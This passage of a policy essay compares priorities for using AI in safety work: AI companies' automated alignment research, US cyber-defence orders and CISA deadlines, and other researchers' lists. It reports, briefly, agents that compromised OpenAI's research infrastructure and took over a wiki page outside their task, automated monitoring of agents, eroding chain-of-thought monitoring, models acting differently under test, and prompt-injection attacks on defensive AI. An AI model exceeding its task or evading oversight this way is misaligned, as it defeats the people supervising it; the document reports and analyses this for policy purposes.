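In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to Soni's (2026) Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so 6% of the computing power doesn't mean 6%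 of the effort. But Leike argued that automation would let companies use computing power to produce alignment research, and safety's share of computing power will matter more as that becomes true.

People still supply what Anthropic calls "research taste". According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment extremely fast but remains much weaker at choosing which problems are worth solving. People also supervise the agents, though mostly indirectly. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. One automated system checks each action before an agent takes it, and another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. Only the 50 or so most urgent reach a person.

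### Google DeepMind and the division of work

Google DeepMind's safety approach, published in April 2025, sets no date for an automated alignment researcher. The company accepts that AI systems doing AI research could sharply speed up progress, but it gives AI a more modest role in alignment. The main method is "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to assess alone. One copy of a model might point out flaws in another copy's answer, and a person would decide whether the criticism was right. As a second line of defence, monitors would watch for harmful actions in case the model was misaligned anyway.

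| Plan | Work that AI takes over first | Work that people keep | Same general model as for capabilities research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023 | Helping to evaluate other models; searching for bad behaviour and suspicious internal patterns | Designing the methods and judging whether they work | Same kind of language model, though OpenAI had hoped that narrower systems would do |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Writing code, solving technical problems, watching over runs | Setting priorities, choosing ideas and results to pursue, deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy | Yes |
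| Anthropic, 2026 | Searching the literature, proposing training methods, running and testing them | Choosing problems, setting the rules, refining methods, reviewing the most urgent alerts | Yes, Claude does both |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Criticising answers and flagging suspicious actions | Deciding difficult cases | Largely, since the model helps to assess its own work |

OpenAI and Anthropic now delegate whole experiments to AI, whereas Google DeepMind's published approach mostly uses AI to help people supervise. DeepMind's approach needs a less capable system, because an AI critic can be useful even if it never has an original idea. But it leaves people with more to do, and they may not keep up if AI starts to produce research much faster.

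### Building the danger in order to remove it

Critics of these plans object that the companies are using safety to justify building the thing that makes AI dangerous. An AI system that can do alignment research at the level of a human expert can also do capabilities research, because both consist largely of designing, running and interpreting machine-learning experiments. The companies can also repeat their argument indefinitely, since each new system is a more powerful model to align, and they can say that aligning it requires a more powerful one.

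The objection is weak against using models that a company already has. If OpenAI's intern exists because it helps make better products, also giving it alignment work adds little danger and may do some good. The objection is much stronger when a company presents alignment as a reason to train the next model, as OpenAI does to some extent when it says it is pursuing automated research "in part" because it could help solve alignment and build defences.

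Leike originally answered that the helper needs only human-level ability in a few subjects and needn't be an independent agent. The systems of 2026 don't fit that description well, because they are general models that act over many steps. In July OpenAI discovered that such agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some training after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki writes that the agents had avoided manipulating people but had taken other actions outside their task.

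Pachocki first replies that progress in alignment has usually depended on general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was crucial to the early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with models that reason in words. These are fair examples, but by his own account more capable models are now eroding chain-of-thought monitoring, so general progress can also undermine safety tools.

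He considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is persuasive if other developers are about to release dangerous systems. It is weaker as a reason to be the first to build such a system, since rivals can copy or steal what the leading company builds.

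Pachocki also says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he doesn't think that greatly speeding up the field would be the right collective choice. These views are compatible because a company can prefer a general slowdown and still not want to slow down alone. Since each of OpenAI's rivals can make the same argument, it is a better argument for a binding agreement than for OpenAI's 2028 goal.

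Anthropic accepts much of that conclusion. Its *When AI builds itself* discusses how far AI already speeds up the company's own AI development. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that rare cases of misalignment could compound until "we lose control of them", and that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development while alignment research caught up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to slow down together, but the company continues to automate its research.

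OpenAI's remaining reply is a promise to slow or stop whenever the risk is unacceptable. There is some evidence that it means this, since in July it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The evidence from August is less reassuring. After early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it, and the computing power for Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so by these figures the total dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI writes that computing power held back from one use will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". It doesn't say that any of it went to alignment research, where it would have gone under Leike's plan.

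Outsiders have trouble checking such promises. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which a group of its agents took over a page on a German wiki. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI may be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

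## Government plans for AI in cyber and infrastructure defence

A government that wants AI to protect a country has to get tools into thousands of networks, many of which it doesn't run, whereas AI companies can use their own models however they choose. The American plans of 2025 and 2026 are much narrower than Buterin's or Forethought's lists, and are mostly about finding and fixing software flaws before someone exploits them. Officials seldom rank the uses of AI they mention, but they give some a deadline, money or a responsible agency. These are usually a better guide to their priorities than the plans' wording.

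### CISA's roadmap and its first trial of AI

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works to protect the US government's civilian networks and critical infrastructure such as the power grid. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes the five lines of effort in the agency's 2023 Roadmap for AI. Only one is about using AI for defence. Under that line, CISA would use AI tools in its own defensive work, but the line doesn't specify what kind of AI. Under another, CISA would help other organisations adopt AI software that is "secure by design", meaning that the manufacturer builds the security in rather than leaving it to the customer. The remaining three cover AI threats to infrastructure, policy work with other agencies and countries, and staff training and recruitment.

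According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, an executive order from President Biden had also told the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to test whether AI could help find and repair flaws in critical government software. CISA ran the trial from late 2023 to early 2024, comparing security products that used AI, including language models, with products that didn't. Alston & Bird's *CISA Releases Findings from its AI Pilot Program on Detecting Critical Vulnerabilities* notes that the trial considered only products already on the market in 2023. CDO Magazine reported that AI worked best as an addition to existing tools and that the improvement was often minimal, even though staff could need a lot of time to learn the new features. The AI tools also sometimes behaved unpredictably, which made problems hard to trace.

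Those findings are now mainly of historical interest. CISA had earlier found little benefit in AI products, but Tarre (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* that in July 2026 the agency was running Mythos, a general frontier model from Anthropic, on the source code of federal software and had already found several flaws. Unlike the first trial, the report doesn't compare Mythos with older tools, so it doesn't show how large the improvement is.

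### The Action Plan and the Cyber Strategy

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommends a set of actions, many with a lead agency. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* reported that the plan urges companies and governments to use AI to protect infrastructure against cyberattacks, and warns that AI systems can themselves be hacked and manipulated. Like the roadmap, the plan addresses secure design, but it puts more weight on adoption. Because these are only recommendations, each power company or hospital must still decide which tools to buy and how to pay for them.

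The White House (2026) followed on 6 March with its Cyber Strategy for America, a seven-page document with six policy pillars meant to guide later action and spending. Each pillar mirrors the policies of earlier governments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026). The AI passages are more distinctive. Cyber Daily quotes a promise to use AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive threat actors", which could include leading an intruder into a decoy system. The administration also wants AI-powered tools to defend federal networks, and fewer obstacles to buying them, according to Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026).

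The strategy also promises to adopt "agentic AI" quickly for both network defence and "disruption". Agentic AI requires autonomy but not necessarily a general model, and its use conflicts with Buterin's preference for tools over agents. Disruption means interfering with attackers' operations, which goes beyond protection, and the strategy as a whole favours a more offensive approach.

Five days later, the White House budget office (OMB) brought federal security chiefs together with technology companies to discuss what AI could do for them. OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists more specific uses than the strategy does: monitoring events on a network, detecting attacks and responding to them, searching for intruders already inside, and investigating afterwards what they did. Many agencies get their AI as part of commercial security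 products, and some have added it to tools they built over many years for their own needs. Participants thought AI was often most effective when it supported skilled staff, who would continue to supervise it, which is a more cautious position than that of the strategy, which promotes the use of agents.

They also reported that basic weaknesses limit what AI can do. Agencies have uneven records of which computers they own, who may use them and how they are set up. An AI monitor can't protect a server that nobody has connected it to, and it can't easily recognise a suspicious login if the agency doesn't know who should have access. Much of the work needed before AI can help is therefore administrative. Each agency also controls its own data, so AI has to work with the data where it is held.

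### The June executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, directed agencies to act on some of these aims by set dates. The Treasury had 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse would find and confirm software flaws, decide which to repair first, and help distribute the patches.

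It would also "deconflict" scanning. If five organisations use similar models to scan the same widely used library, its maintainers may receive five reports of the same flaw and have to work out that they are duplicates. A shared list would spare them some of that work and let the scanners move on to other software.

Homeland Security had the same 30 days to issue directives and guidance through CISA. These were to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools, and make it easier for agencies, states and infrastructure operators to get such tools. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators. The access could include "covered frontier models" where appropriate.

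The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A specialised hacking model might therefore qualify, although the models that prompted the policy, such as Mythos, are general-purpose. Under the order, the government invites developers to give it access to a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to help choose the partners who get early access. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so a developer can refuse.

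The order provides no new money, and everything in it is subject to what Congress has appropriated. It gives OMB 30 days to check whether existing grant programmes have funds for people developing advanced AI to detect software flaws. This is the only use of AI for which the order directs officials to look for grants.

### Three days for the worst flaws

Eight days after the order, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to repair known flaws. An earlier directive had set the same deadline, usually 14 days, for every recent flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. The new directive instead bases the deadline on whether people can reach the affected machine from outside the agency's network, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step of using it, and whether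 the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the machine.

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for each flaw, so an agency only has to work out whether its machines are exposed. The 16 possible combinations of answers lead to five kinds of deadline, which the security company Tenable describes in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

| Kind of flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, and it gives them total control | Three days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
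| Not yet in the catalogue, but on an exposed machine, open to automated attack and giving total control | Three days |
| Most other flaws in the catalogue, and some serious ones outside it | 14 days |
| Lower risk, such as a flaw open to automated attack that gives partial control of an unexposed machine | 60 days |
| None of the four risk factors | The next scheduled major upgrade |

An agency may get more time to fix a flaw if it takes the affected machine off the public internet, and less if CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue. Short deadlines should be rare. When CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's records, about 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

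Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how they manage. The law firm Wiley Rein calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It points out that three days is enough only if a patch or other remedy already exists, and that the directive doesn't cover flaws without one. Tenable, which sells software for managing flaws, quotes figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches that also suggest the pace will be difficult. Organisations took a median of 43 days to resolve flaws fully, far longer than three days, and in 2025 they fully repaired only 26% of those in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. These figures are for organisations in general, not agencies specifically.

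Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes how the agency expects staff to use the three days. They should work out whether they have an emergency within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue. They should save evidence from the machines' memory and install critical patches within a day, look for intruders on the second day, and deliver a report by the end of the third.

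The directive mentions AI only as a threat and doesn't require agencies to use it. CISA issued the directive on the grounds that AI increases the number of flaws people find and may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Tenable argues that people alone can't keep answering the four questions for thousands of flaws on thousands of machines. This is plausible, but an accurate inventory and ordinary scanning software could do much of the work. The slow part is often finding every affected machine, testing the patch and scheduling the installation, so AI that only finds more flaws would add to the backlog.

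The directive legally binds only civilian federal agencies, as a CISA official explained to AFCEA. CISA also encourages states and infrastructure operators to follow it, and it will affect some private companies through their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, has made matching rules mandatory by the same December date.

### Gold Eagle and the autumn plans

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline for forming it. The announcement date comes from Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, another Wiley Rein alert, says that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the renamed defence department) manage Gold Eagle together and that companies and states are setting up similar schemes.

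Gold Eagle is the clearest case of a government asking for frontier AI by name. The White House says it will use "frontier AI capabilities" to stay ahead of adversaries and will send defenders prioritised information about threats and repairs. By the time of the announcement, it had begun to receive and sort reports of flaws. It relies on the government's existing powers and resources. The announcement doesn't give the number of flaws Gold Eagle has handled or the number its members have repaired. The number repaired would be a much better measure of its value, since an attacker who obtained a long list of unrepaired flaws could use it.

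CISA's next strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, came out in October. According to *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec, 2026), the agency wants to find and remove intruders' access to critical infrastructure before they use it. It plans to modernise the computers that control physical equipment, invest in tools for faster alerts and decisions, and equip advisers in its ten regional offices. Some of these tools may well use AI, since specialised systems are well suited to spotting anomalies in how industrial equipment behaves. The plan mentions "superintelligence", however, as a new technology to secure, alongside quantum computing. The word probably means AI in general, since the president prefers to call AI "super intelligence". CISA also set itself a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress, according to *CISA plans service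 review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presented the modernisation of federal systems as part of a coordinated government-wide effort. Arcand's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), a report for the conservative site Townhall, highlights new staff and initiatives.

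| Plan | Who has to act | Deadline or money | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 AI Action Plan* | Federal agencies; operators are encouraged to | Recommended actions | AI tools in general |
| Cyber Strategy, March 2026 | Federal agencies, with private companies | Meant to guide later spending | AI tools, especially agents |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Treasury, Homeland Security, Department of War and others; AI companies may take part | 30 or 60 days for most steps; a search for existing grants | Frontier models for some defenders, otherwise any AI tools |
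| Directive 26-04, June 2026 | Civilian federal agencies | Three, 14 or 60 days for most flaws | None required |
| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | Treasury, CISA and Department of War; companies volunteer | Existing resources | Frontier AI |
| CISA 2030, October 2026 | CISA and its partners | A year of reviews; planned investment in tools | Mostly unspecified |

Judging by its deadlines, the American government's first priority is finding and repairing software flaws. Deception and the search for hidden intruders appear in the strategy or the March meeting, but the June order sets no deadline for either. Most of the order's deadlines are for starting something. The Treasury, for example, can meet its deadline by forming a clearinghouse, even if no software becomes safer. Only Directive 26-04 sets a deadline for each repair, and it doesn't require AI.

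### British and European measures

In November 2024 the British government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with initial funding of £8.22 million. It brings intelligence and defence bodies together with universities to study how AI changes cyber threats and could improve defences. Unlike the June order, the plan includes a specific sum of money, but it funds research and doesn't require anyone to repair anything.

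The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, creates a network of national and cross-border centres that detect threats and share warnings. Member states join voluntarily, and the EU can pay part of the cost. The act mentions AI and data analysis among the tools the network should help develop. It doesn't require frontier models, and specialised systems can look for unusual patterns in pooled data. The American plans may rely more on frontier models because American companies build many of the strongest ones and their government can ask for early access.

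Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets a stricter deadline. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. CISA's directive instead places the duty on the agencies that use the software. Involving manufacturers early makes sense because they can write one patch for all their customers. After reporting a flaw, though, the manufacturer still has to fix it, and customers have to install the patch. Neither the EU rule nor CISA's directive requires the use of AI.

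### Whether CISA can do its part

The American plans give CISA a lot of work after it has lost many of its staff. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, published shortly before the June order, about a third of its workforce had left since the start of 2025. The president's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more jobs, about a quarter of those remaining. CISA hadn't replaced its chief AI officer and was not among the first agencies to receive Mythos. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that he associates the agency with its former director's claim that the 2020 election was the most secure ever held.

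Former officials told Axios that CISA would normally help the White House understand how threats are changing, but now lacked the staff to do so. Someone in the industry said companies no longer knew whom to share intelligence with. This is a particular problem for a voluntary clearinghouse, which depends on companies reporting what they find. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, argues more broadly that the March strategy expanded the government's ambitions while cuts reduced its ability to carry them out.

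Some experts doubted that CISA had protected infrastructure very well even before the cuts, so the country may have lost less than the staff numbers suggest. But the Treasury may not do better, because it knows banks well and the clearinghouse also has to serve water utilities. The administration has begun to rebuild CISA's workforce. The agency's acting director told employees that it would hire more than 300 people for essential roles, and the June order widened a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. Three hundred is well under half of the 766 jobs that the budget proposed to cut, though, and new staff need time to learn the work.

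CISA's position improved after the Axios report. It issued Directive 26-04, joined the management of Gold Eagle and began testing Mythos. But in October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure organisations and civil society, and Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it. CISA therefore has a large role in carrying out repairs but apparently much less influence over the government's wider AI policy. This may work if the task force consults CISA, since infrastructure operators are supposed to deal with that agency.

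### Organisations that can't use the tools

Even a well-staffed CISA would have trouble helping the least prepared organisations. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI could transform cyber defence but won't do so automatically. Large technology companies have the money and motive to protect themselves, but small businesses, local utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software often lack money, urgency and technical knowledge. CSIS wants every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences within months, because China may already have comparable AI models or may develop them in just under a year.

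Access to a model solves only part of this problem. Suppose a small water utility has no security staff and runs its pumps with a control system bought 15 years ago. Under the June order, it might get help from a frontier model, which reports a serious flaw in the system. Someone at the utility has to understand the report and judge whether the flaw is real. If the manufacturer no longer supports the product, someone has to write a patch for that installation, test it, and perhaps stop the pumps to install it. AI could draft the patch, but the utility bears the risk of interrupting the water supply. CSIS expects old and industrial systems to need some custom fixes like this, and thinks getting those systems repaired will take a combination of expertise, funding and pressure.

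CSIS sees some hope in the move to cloud services, which can give small organisations the same protection as large ones. It adds that some organisations won't move and that the connection to the cloud can remain a weak point. Even after moving, the utility would still have a controller at each pump.

Its proposals are meant to supply what these organisations lack. Congress would require, or at least reward, searching for flaws and using AI defences, and would fund this work in poorer sectors. Technology companies would release some of their security tools as open source, and a non-profit could pool money and expertise for open-source maintainers. OMB would also use the government's buying power. Agencies would write minimum security requirements with help from companies such as those in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders early access to Mythos. Six months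 later, all software that the government and its contractors buy would have to meet those requirements.

For the longer term, CSIS wants a new federally funded research centre. CISA would design a better system for tracking breaches, and the centre would run it, remove identifying details and publish trends every quarter. These trends would show which defences are failing. Neither the June order nor Gold Eagle's announcement provides for this. CSIS would also go further than the order on new models. It supports a 30-day government review before release, but would make the review compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and would test for deceptive behaviour as well as dangerous skills.

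The case for requiring AI defences quickly is weaker than the case for paying for repairs. CSIS says the best results so far come from controlled tests or pilots rather than wide use. It also warns that attackers can use carefully worded instructions to make a defensive AI system reveal private information or work against its owner. A small utility would probably be among the last to notice such an attack. A legal duty to install such a system could leave the utility with a new weakness that nobody on its staff can manage.

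Repairing open-source software has fewer of these drawbacks. When a maintainer fixes a library, every organisation that uses it can benefit without running an AI model, and CSIS wants general-purpose patches to be public for this reason. Small organisations would still have to install the update or pay a supplier to do it, but that is much easier than running their own AI defence. The government could also begin funding these repairs before anyone has settled who should lead.

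## Which tasks come first on each list, and why the orders differ

Only one of the six bodies of work states a first choice. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. For the other five, readers have to infer an order from emphasis, spending or deadlines.

| Body of work | Task put first | Stated or inferred | Threat it answers | Criterion |
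|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential technology development | None, because it is a rule for choosing | Neither | Any dangerous technology that could arrive before its countermeasure | Whether protection can come first |
| Buterin's d/acc | Pandemic defence | Inferred from emphasis and from Balvi's spending | Natural and engineered diseases, and central control of the response | Favours defence and needs no central authority |
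| Forethought | Automated alignment research and forecasting | Inferred from the examples in its advice | Existential risk during rapid AI progress | Leverage, timing and neglect by the market |
| Carlsmith | Automated alignment research | Stated | Misaligned AI | Importance |
| AI companies' alignment plans | Automated research, including alignment research | Inferred from their goals | Misaligned AI | Leverage, since each system can help align the next |
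| Government cyber plans | Finding and repairing software flaws | Inferred from deadlines | Hostile states and criminals | Urgency, and what agencies can do now |

Some of these inferences are much better supported than others. CISA's three-day deadline is good evidence of its priorities, because agencies may have to put off other work to meet it. Forethought's entry rests on two examples in its advice to readers, collecting datasets for automating alignment research and building forecasting systems. Forethought adds in a footnote that there is nothing definitive about its three clusters. Buterin opens *d/acc* with an imagined pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months, but that doesn't show he would fund vaccines before secure phones.

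Which task comes first for the AI companies depends on the evidence used. Their published goals suggest it is automated research. Measured by computing power, it is making models more capable, at least at Anthropic, where safety took about 6% of research computing power in a sample week.

### Common and rare entries

Cybersecurity is on nearly every list, but for different reasons. Buterin hopes secure phones and digital wallets will leave governments with less reason to hunt down hackers. Forethought is mainly concerned about thieves copying powerful models, Carlsmith about a rogue AI escaping or taking over other computers, and CISA about intruders in federal networks. Repairing widely used software would help with all of these problems. Securing the data centre that holds a frontier model would help with the problems that concern Forethought and Carlsmith, but would do little to protect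 a town's water supply.

Biological monitoring is the next most common task. Bostrom's early examples included sensors, IFP has a project on detecting pathogens by sequencing, and Buterin, Forethought and Carlsmith include disease surveillance. The companies' alignment plans and the governments' cyber plans leave it out, but disease is outside their scope. Automated safety research is about as common. Forethought, Carlsmith and the companies propose it, and IFP's second round includes AI agents that search other models for hidden objectives. Buterin supports alignment research but doesn't list automating it.

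Only Forethought lists AI for philosophy, and only Buterin emphasizes digital identity that reveals no names. Negotiation tools appear on Forethought's and Carlsmith's lists, and IFP has suggested AI mediators. A task may appear on few lists because it is a poor idea or because nobody is responsible for it. Either reason could explain why the other lists omit philosophy, since it has no obvious customer and no agreed test of success.

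### The danger each author fears

Which task comes first probably depends mostly on which danger the writer fears. Carlsmith doubts that outside defences would hold against a superintelligent system, so he puts work on the system's motives ahead of work on those defences. Someone who mainly fears misuse has less reason to put motives first, because an AI that faithfully obeys a terrorist is still dangerous. To that person, software patches, vaccines and screening of DNA orders would look like better places to start.

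Carlsmith considers his project closely related to d/acc but narrower. He notes that Buterin is interested in technology of every kind and in problems as different as Covid and authoritarianism, while Carlsmith himself wants to apply AI labour only to the alignment problem. He thinks this narrower focus makes it easier to see how the safety feedback loop could start.

Buterin's fear of concentrated power affects both which technologies he chooses and how he wants them built. *d/acc* describes resistance to public scrutiny in biotechnology, including vaccines, as a mild and usually overlooked form of centralised control. He wants vaccine recipes to be open, though a health ministry might be satisfied with a secret one that works.

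Governments that fear hostile states also accept tools that Buterin would avoid. In its strategy, the American government promises to disrupt attackers' operations. Buterin has warned that military technology easily has unintended consequences. For example, someone may start building it with the war in Ukraine in mind and a year later be looking at a completely different war in Gaza.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a large group of experts judged several dangers to be serious rather than settling on one. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds to make it clearer where they agree and disagree. According to MIT Sloan, the experts considered the years 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios, business as usual and stronger efforts to reduce the risks. Even with what the study calls pragmatic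 mitigations, they put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for five of the 24 risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. They put all 24 above 5%.

This gives some support to the authors who spread their efforts, and to Buterin's concern about power. Misaligned AI is not named among the five, though it overlaps with dangerous capabilities. Its absence is only weak evidence against Carlsmith's order, because a system that could overpower humanity might arrive after 2030, and a catastrophe can be far less severe than the loss of control he has in mind. None of the tasks in the table directly addresses environmental harm or inequality.

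### Criteria that change the order

People who fear the same danger can still order the tasks differently if one ranks by readiness and another by importance. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* separates "pipeline automation", in which AI carries out a process that people designed, from "research automation", in which AI also comes up with the ideas. Its author thinks AI can already take over many safety pipelines, but is much more sceptical about research automation. Someone who ranks by readiness would begin with a pipeline, such as running a fixed set of tests on every new model. Carlsmith ranks by importance and puts automating the whole research process first.

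Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 fall between the two. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data as well as test them, which goes beyond a pipeline. But people had already chosen the problem and how to score it. The researchers picked ten alignment failures for the agents to reduce, and they note that public benchmarks already measure many such failures, including deception, flattery and the bypassing of safeguards.

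A less important task can rank first if the market is neglecting it. Forethought expects extra effort to bring forward commercially obvious or fashionable applications by perhaps only weeks or months, but others by many months or even years. Suppose that having a security tool for a year prevents 6 units of harm, and having a negotiation tool for a year prevents 2. If companies are about to sell the security tool anyway, a grant might bring it forward by one month and prevent half a unit. The same grant might bring the negotiation tool forward by a year and prevent 2 units. The grant would then be better spent on the negotiation tool, provided that it really does bring the tool forward by that much.

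Ranking tasks by leverage can put preparatory work ahead of every protective task. Forethought suggests collecting researchers' working notes and conversations, because developers could later use them to train AI systems in the same field. These records wouldn't protect anyone directly, but they could speed up everything those systems do. Forethought also recommends leaving some current work until AI can do it cheaply, even if it is important, so that work moves down the list.

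### Who is supposed to act

A list's audience also limits which tasks can sensibly come first. CISA doesn't develop frontier models, but it can order civilian agencies to patch their computers. Anthropic has no power to make a federal agency replace an old server, though it can have thousands of copies of Claude run experiments. Forethought writes mainly for people who already work on existential risk, so it favours tools that many of them can build in parallel.

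Buterin looks for measures that work without anyone in charge, while a health ministry with the power to close schools might choose others. In his 2042 story, about 60% of people wear a mask when an air tester finds the virus and stay home when they test positive. Filters have already reduced transmission, so these steps are enough to shrink the outbreak.

Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the Delphi study, told MIT Sloan that one of its main purposes was to work out who needs to do what differently. The experts thought the people and organisations most vulnerable to AI risks are often poorly placed to address them. Small water utilities are an example. A list that puts software repair first still needs to include who will repair these utilities' software.

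Six bodies of work are too few to separate these causes cleanly, because people often join organisations that can act on what they fear. Carlsmith and OpenAI offer a partial test. Carlsmith made his case in a series of essays and OpenAI develops its own models, yet both gave priority to automating alignment research because they feared misaligned AI. In their case, the danger seems to have mattered more than who would act.

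### The Singapore Consensus

Group exercises can show whether other researchers share one author's priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference of AI researchers. A second conference in May 2026 had more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes and universities, and led to a new edition in July. The writers drafted it from the *International AI Safety Report* and recent work on research priorities, then revised it over several rounds of comments from a 14-member steering committee and the other participants.

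The contributors singled out three areas as critical after the events of the previous year, though they didn't vote on an order and accept that they don't all agree on how to rank the research. One is preventing and withstanding misuse, above all cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. Another is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and which the contributors estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The third is testing and controlling AI systems that resist oversight, for instance by behaving differently when they detect a test.

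The 2025 edition grouped research under risk assessment, development and control. The new edition adds societal resilience, or preparing society for the failures and attacks that prevention does not stop. Under that heading, the contributors want AI tools that favour cyber defenders, faster patching of critical infrastructure and worldwide screening of DNA orders. This brings the Consensus closer to Buterin, IFP and the American government. Its support for hardware that can prove compliance without exposing company secrets also matches Forethought's interest in verification.

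It gives much less support to the first choice of Carlsmith and the companies. The contributors treat the use of AI to oversee AI mainly as a problem for researchers to study, because nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. They do want better ways for weaker systems to supervise stronger ones, but warn that developers could use these methods to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. They use the term "safetywashing" for research that people justify by safety but that has no net safety value. A method that made automated alignment research possible could face the same criticism if a company mainly used it to train its next model sooner.

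The Consensus also covers present harms that the six bodies of work mostly leave out, such as sexual abuse images and chatbots that reinforce vulnerable users' dangerous beliefs. Its contributors consider the science on abuse images fairly mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A list of research or tools to speed up would easily omit a problem like that. The Consensus doesn't cover negotiation between states or policy research, so it leaves much of Forethought's list unassessed.

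### The 2025 expert survey

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ranks areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate 105 areas, 53 rated at least one between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave a "promise" score of up to 25.

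The five highest scores went to:

1. forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow (21.25)
2. testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22)
3. testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of the situation (20.19)
4. monitoring AI agents (19.70)
5. testing models' hacking abilities (19.13)

A single rating could change the exact order. Only three people rated the importance of the winning area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its score would have been about 18.4 and it would have come sixth. The best-supported result near the top is for the area just below these five, detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities, which 16 people rated. O'Brien and colleagues also recruited many respondents from among people who had written papers in these areas and asked them to rate those they knew, so some probably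 favoured their own subjects.

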